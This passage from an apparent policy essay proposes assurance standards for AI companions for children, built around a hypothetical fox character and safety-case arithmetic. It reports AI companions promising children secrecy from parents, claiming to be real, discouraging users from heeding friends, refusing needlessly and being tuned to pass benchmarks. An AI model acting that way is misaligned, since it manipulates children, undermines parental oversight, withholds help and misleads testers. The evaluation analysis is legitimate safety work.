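Logs also can't fully replace the simulated child. Suppose researchers replay Maya's messages to a new version of Bracken. If it refuses to invent a password for the den, her next recorded message may make no sense, because she was replying to the old version, which had agreed. The researchers can fairly test only the new version's next reply at each point, given the original conversation up to then. To find out what Maya would have done after a refusal, they would need either Maya herself or a simulated child.

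## What a meaningful assurance standard would require

Assurance is evidence and argument that a product meets a stated level of safety, and outsiders must be able to check both. Even if Bracken, the talking fox, passes its tests with simulated children, the company behind it still has to explain why those results should hold for a real child like Maya.

Parents usually get something weaker. A promise only expresses what a company intends. A process certificate shows that the company followed certain procedures, regardless of how its product behaves. A rating is more useful because an outsider has examined the product, but it needn't specify how often the product may fail.

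The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens shows what can happen without an agreed test. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports that Tom Siegel, head of the Youth AI Safety Institute, called the August launch a marketing announcement that the engineering didn't back up. OpenAI replied that the Institute's testing didn't reflect how the safeguards work in practice. They also disagree about what some safeguards are for, which more testing can't resolve. For example, parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT goes into a study mode, but teenagers can easily leave it. The Institute counts this as a failure, while OpenAI says it made the mode flexible on purpose.

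### A safety case for the fox

A safety case is a claim about a product in a particular use, evidence for the claim, and an argument that connects the two. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. The format lets a critic challenge each step separately.

Bracken's company might claim that fewer than one in 100 children who use the fox daily for three months will hear it promise to keep a secret from a parent. The limit is invented for this example. Let $a$ be the share of daily chats in which a child asks for such a promise, and $b$ the chance that Bracken agrees when asked. Over 90 days, the average number of promises per child is $90ab$. The share of children who hear at least one can't be higher than that, so the claim holds if

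$$90\,a\,b < 0.01$$

Suppose early users ask for secrecy in one chat out of 50. Then $a$ is 0.02, and $b$ must be below 0.56%, or about one in 180. By the $3/n$ rule, the company needs about 540 test conversations in which a child asks for secrecy and Bracken never agrees. If Bracken agreed in ten of 500 such requests, or 2%, up to 3.6% of children could hear a promise, and Bracken would fail under the stated limit. The design codes and companion laws don't specify whether that result is a pass or a fail.

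| Step in the argument | Evidence | How a critic could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Children ask for secrecy in about one chat out of 50 | Automatic counts from early users' chats | Children may ask more often as they grow attached |
| Bracken agrees less than once in 180 requests from simulated children | 540 clean conversations, each with its own scenario | Many scenarios may be versions of the same idea |
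| Real children ask in much the same ways (weakest step) | Studies of harmless play and volunteers' chats | Nobody can list every way a nine-year-old might ask |
| Bracken is as reliable late in a chat as early | The same request at turns 5, 50 and 200 | Months of use may differ from one long chat |
| The company would notice a change | Monitoring and repeat tests | The monitor may miss the same promises as the guard model |

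The comparison with real children is the weakest step because running more simulations doesn't strengthen it. Bracken could refuse 10,000 plain requests for secrecy and still give in when Maya says the bowl comes under den rules. A guard that checks Bracken's replies would make the argument depend less on this step, since there are probably fewer ways to promise secrecy than to ask for it.

A safety case can also give false comfort. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people behind its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A company that is fond of its own AI companion could easily make the same assumption, so it needs an outsider whose job is to challenge the case.

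### What existing standards would catch

IEEE (2021), an engineering association, based its Standard 2089 on the principles of the 5Rights Foundation, the charity behind the children's AI code. To conform, a company must show that it completed the required tasks of nine processes and achieved their outcomes. It must decide which risks are tolerable, test its design with a group that includes children, control later changes and collect field data at regular intervals. These tasks should catch a company that never thought about secrecy. But the company sets its own criteria for tolerable risk, so one that accepted a promise in every 20th chat could probably still conform. The standard doesn't require independent roles or an expert in child development.

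However, it includes an outline for a "Case for Age Appropriate Conformity", which it compares to a safety case. A regulator could add a maximum failure rate to that outline instead of starting again. According to IEEE Spectrum, the association also runs a related certification programme.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. ISO calls its approach "risk-based, process-oriented". Bracken's company would have to assess risks, audit its own work and correct problems, but it would set its own objectives. An auditor might discover that nobody at the company dealt with parents' complaints about secrets. But the certificate would cover the company's management, and parents would learn nothing from it about a 2% failure rate. ISO/IEC (2025) adds rules for the bodies that issue such certificates, including how they choose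 audit teams and set the length of audits.

A toy version of Bracken would face much stricter physical tests. *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys*, a notice from the US product safety regulator, says the standard covers "mechanical, chemical, and other hazards". ASTM International, which publishes the standard, lists recent changes to the rules on batteries, projectiles, sound levels and phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic). An inspector would find a loose battery cover, but the fox could pass these tests even if it promised every child to keep their secrets.

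The Toy Association's *Statement on AI & Internet Connected Toys / Internet of Things* says that toys sold in the US must comply with over 100 standards and tests for physical safety. Conversation is a separate problem, and *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) found in tests that AI toys can have disturbing conversations. ASTM International's *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard* announces new guidance on AI in a separate guide, and quotes a member who recommends a safety assessment before a company sells an AI product. Such an assessment might prompt the toymaker to ask about secrets.

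Product standards can save lives. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, hairdryers electrocuted an average of 13 people a year before the testing organisation UL toughened its standards in the early 1990s, and one person in the seven years afterwards. Hairdryers of the same model all behave in much the same way, but Bracken may refuse a request from Maya on Monday and agree to it on Tuesday, so a standard for companions has to limit how often they fail.

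Common Sense Media's ratings come closest to testing what children experience. The organization's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes tests of whole products, over single and multiple turns, with child protections switched on where possible. Each product receives one of five risk levels. A severe harm makes a product unacceptable even if it is infrequent, and good results in other areas can't offset it. Products must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

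These tests could well catch Bracken promising secrecy, but the testers may never get to it, because the Institute concentrates on the products children use most and a small fox app isn't one of them. Ratings also go out of date. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI dates from April 2025, six months before Character.AI moved to shut under-18s out of its chats. And because Common Sense Media opposes all social companions for minors, it might give an app with good safeguards the same verdict as one without them.

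Standards bodies have started to address companions directly. In February, IEEE (2026) approved 7014.1, a recommended practice for AI that imitates empathy. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* says the standard's 29 recommendations cover children, emotional dependency, sycophancy and crises. These should lead Bracken's company to question a card that calls the fox a good friend, but they do not impose limits.

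IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction*, a project authorised in June, will cover attachment to robots around children. It applies to physical robots, so it could cover the toy fox but probably not the app. In the UK, *Growing up in a digital world* (2026), from the national standards body BSI, proposes a fast-track chatbot standard with minimum expectations for personas, risk assessment and testing. BSI is also considering a child safety certificate. The tests required by the chatbot standard could catch Bracken's promises if they include long, innocent chats.

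### Eight requirements

A standard for companions should test the whole product, even if the rented model scores well on its own, because the card, memory and guard model can each change what a child hears. For Bracken, this means testing the released app with a week of stored summaries, and speech recognition too if the company sells the toy.

Testers should judge whole conversations that are at least as long as 95% of children's real chats. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) makes a related case for judging patterns of interaction instead of types of product, since a general chatbot can become a companion in private. At a workshop for the paper, industry and child experts used realistic teenage scenarios to see how chatbot replies shifted from tool-like help towards a relationship.

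Reports should give both the share of conversations that fail and how the risk of failure changes from turn to turn. Suppose one fox has a 0.5% risk at every turn, while another has no risk for the first ten turns and a 1% risk at every turn after that. By turn 20, about 9.5% of conversations have failed with either fox. By turn 40, the figures are 18% and 26%. The total at turn 20 doesn't show this difference, and clearing the context every ten turns might help only the second fox.

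Tests should cover both innocent and hostile pressure, with separate results for each, because an average would not show how the companion responds to either. Toy standards already do something similar. ASTM International says that F963 addresses hazards from "normal use, or a certain degree of abuse". Hostile tests show how well Bracken holds up against a teenager trying to break it, while innocent tests matter more for rules that exist only on the card.

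The standard should count needless refusals as failures. Otherwise the company could pass by making Bracken change the subject whenever Maya mentions feeling lonely at lunch. The standard should also set separate limits for unsafe replies and needless refusals, because a single combined score would let warmth make up for dangerous advice.

The company should set its pass levels in writing before it sees any results. A team that measures a 2% failure rate just before a planned launch will find reasons to accept it. The same document should define each type of failure, which would have exposed the disagreement over Study Hours before testing started.

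Each new model or prompt should trigger new tests, because even rewording a character prompt can change how a model responds to attacks. Any certificate should name the version it covers and lapse when that version changes.

Finally, the company should monitor incidents during use and report serious ones to an outside body. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a test with four ChatGPT accounts for simulated 13-year-olds, each linked to a parent's account. The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the testers first bringing up suicide or self-harm. The American and Canadian parents still had no alert at least five days after the testing ended. Four accounts are too few to show whether country made the difference, but a laboratory that tested only in London might have missed the problem.

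### Cost, gaming and independence

Computing for these tests may cost less than small firms fear. If it costs five cents to simulate and judge a conversation, 540 of them cost $27. The scenarios cost far more, because an expert who spends 15 minutes on each would need 135 hours, and that covers only secrecy. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) puts the Institute's annual budget at $20 million, though the Institute also does research and public education.

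Shared scenarios would do the most to make testing easier for small firms. Common Sense Media (2026) plans to publish open-source evaluations that developers can run themselves. Small firms could also buy a model and guard that someone else has already tested, then test only what their own card and memory change. Repeating the full test after every edit would be the heaviest burden, so firms could run a short test after small edits and save the full test for a new model. An exemption for small firms is harder to defend, because Maya needs the same protection whatever the company's revenue.

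Shared tests are easier to game, and Common Sense Media warns that a company can improve its benchmark score without removing the underlying harm. A standard could publish the method and some examples but keep other scenarios secret until after they are used. If Bracken failed 0.5% of the public scenarios and 4% of the secret ones, the company had probably tuned the fox to the test. Tests for needless refusals also need secret scenarios, since a company could teach Bracken a few warm replies to the lonely children in the published ones. However, outsiders can't criticise a secret scenario until its release. The testing methods are also unsettled. Torney describes a new project with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to find out which ones are reliable, so a standard should set a date for its own revision.

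Independence matters most in choosing the scenarios and pass levels. If the company chooses them, even an honest auditor may only confirm that the company ran an easy test of its own design. If companies pay into a common fund and a regulator assigns the auditor, the auditor can't lose a client by writing a harsh report. Common Sense Media has a milder conflict of interest, because Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest help fund its Institute. The Institute bars funders' current employees from its advisory board, and its rating of ChatGPT shows no sign of leniency towards OpenAI.

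Privacy is the most serious objection to monitoring. To learn how often children ask the companion to keep a secret, the company has to analyse the chats that contain those secrets. Brinsa warns that a buyer might acquire children's chats in a bankruptcy. The company could count requests automatically, delete the text soon afterwards and keep only short extracts from suspected failures. That would be enough to estimate $a$ and track risk by turn, but investigators would sometimes lack the earlier messages that explain a failure. That loss is reasonable for a broken promise about a bowl, but it may not be for a suspected grooming case.

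No technique removes disagreement over what failure rate is acceptable. Common Sense Media accepts that neither people nor AI get it right every time, and bases its thresholds partly on clinical advice. Its overall scale uses words such as "infrequent", which two testers could apply differently. A numerical limit is easier to check, but a company that publishes one admits that it expects some children to hear a bad reply. The discomfort of admitting this is probably one reason companies prefer promises. Limits should depend on severity, allowing far fewer replies that encourage self-harm than replies that promise to keep a secret about a bowl.

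### Bans, targeted rules and the burden of proof

Common Sense Media says no one under 18 should use social AI companions. Its report *Social AI Companions* describes tests in which companions claimed to be real and discouraged users from listening to friends who worried about their use of the companions. The report treats attachment as part of the design. If that is right, a fox companion that passed all its tests could do more harm than one that failed, because children would trust it and stay longer. Adolescents also learn from disagreement and embarrassment with other people, according to Neugnot-Cerioli, and an agreeable companion offers little of either.

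This is a good argument against companions built to maximise attachment, but a weaker one against all AI characters. According to the same page, 80% of teenage companion users still spend more time with real friends. The experts Neugnot-Cerioli consulted had more confidence in systems with a clear purpose, and a fox character that helps a child invent stories for 20 minutes might be one. A ban by product type would also miss the general chatbots that many children confide in.

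ITIF would target documented harms and leave most other choices to parents. It proposes that parents mark a device as a child's once, during set-up. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark, so chatbots wouldn't need to collect identity documents. ITIF also supports rules for conversations about suicide, but opposes mandatory time limits and bans for all minors. Under this approach, families could make different choices for a lonely 16-year-old and a nine-year-old, and adults would avoid age checks. But it works only for parents who know that their child uses a companion. ITIF also warns policymakers against making sycophancy a scapegoat, which is hard to reconcile with the results from Replika, where most replies that supported a risky intention were harmful.

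Participants in BSI's discussion wanted companies to prove that digital services are safe for children before release, as makers of physical products must. The company has the money, the product and the logs, and a child can't meaningfully agree to take part in an experiment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) similarly prefers legal duties to voluntary commitments. BSI also says that companies have weaker commercial reasons to adopt child safety standards than cybersecurity standards, because a security breach hurts the business directly.

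Nobody can prove a conversational product completely safe. Without a stated limit on the proof required, the demand becomes either a ban or a paperwork exercise, depending on who reviews the file. Delay would also hold back products that could help. Neugnot-Cerioli sees a real opportunity in supportive tools for anxious or isolated teenagers, although these teenagers may also be the most drawn to a relationship with AI. Putting the burden of proof on companies is still the best of the three approaches for a product like Bracken, provided the regulator first states what evidence would be enough.

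### What evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. Slow account linking, which OpenAI blamed for many of the missed parental alerts, can't fully explain them. In the test Brinsa describes, the researchers had linked the accounts at least a day earlier, and two of the four parents still received no alert. Repeating the test with a few hundred accounts would give a usable miss rate. OpenAI also says it now shows hotline resources to under-18s more often, while the Institute found that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases that called for a crisis referral. Both can be true. Testing ChatGPT on an agreed set of cases would show how many it still misses.

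Longer studies could test whether companions displace friendships by following children who use them and similar children who don't. If a year with an AI fox like Bracken left friendships unchanged, the case for a total ban would be weaker. If the children who used companions saw their friends less, parental controls would look inadequate, especially if few parents had switched them on.

Other disputes involve both facts and values. OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks, with some extra protections in the meantime, so the Institute's week-long test may have ended too early to show whether the prediction works. A longer test could resolve that, but whether a child who has said she is 13 should wait two weeks for full protection is a value judgment.

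Evidence also can't determine how many broken promises are acceptable, or how much privacy a nine-year-old should have from her mother. Some parents would object to Bracken even if it never broke a rule, because they don't want a company to supply their daughter's friend. Others would accept an occasional lapse so that their child has a playmate on a lonely afternoon. Both families can use a standard to learn how often the fox fails, but they still have to decide whether to accept it.
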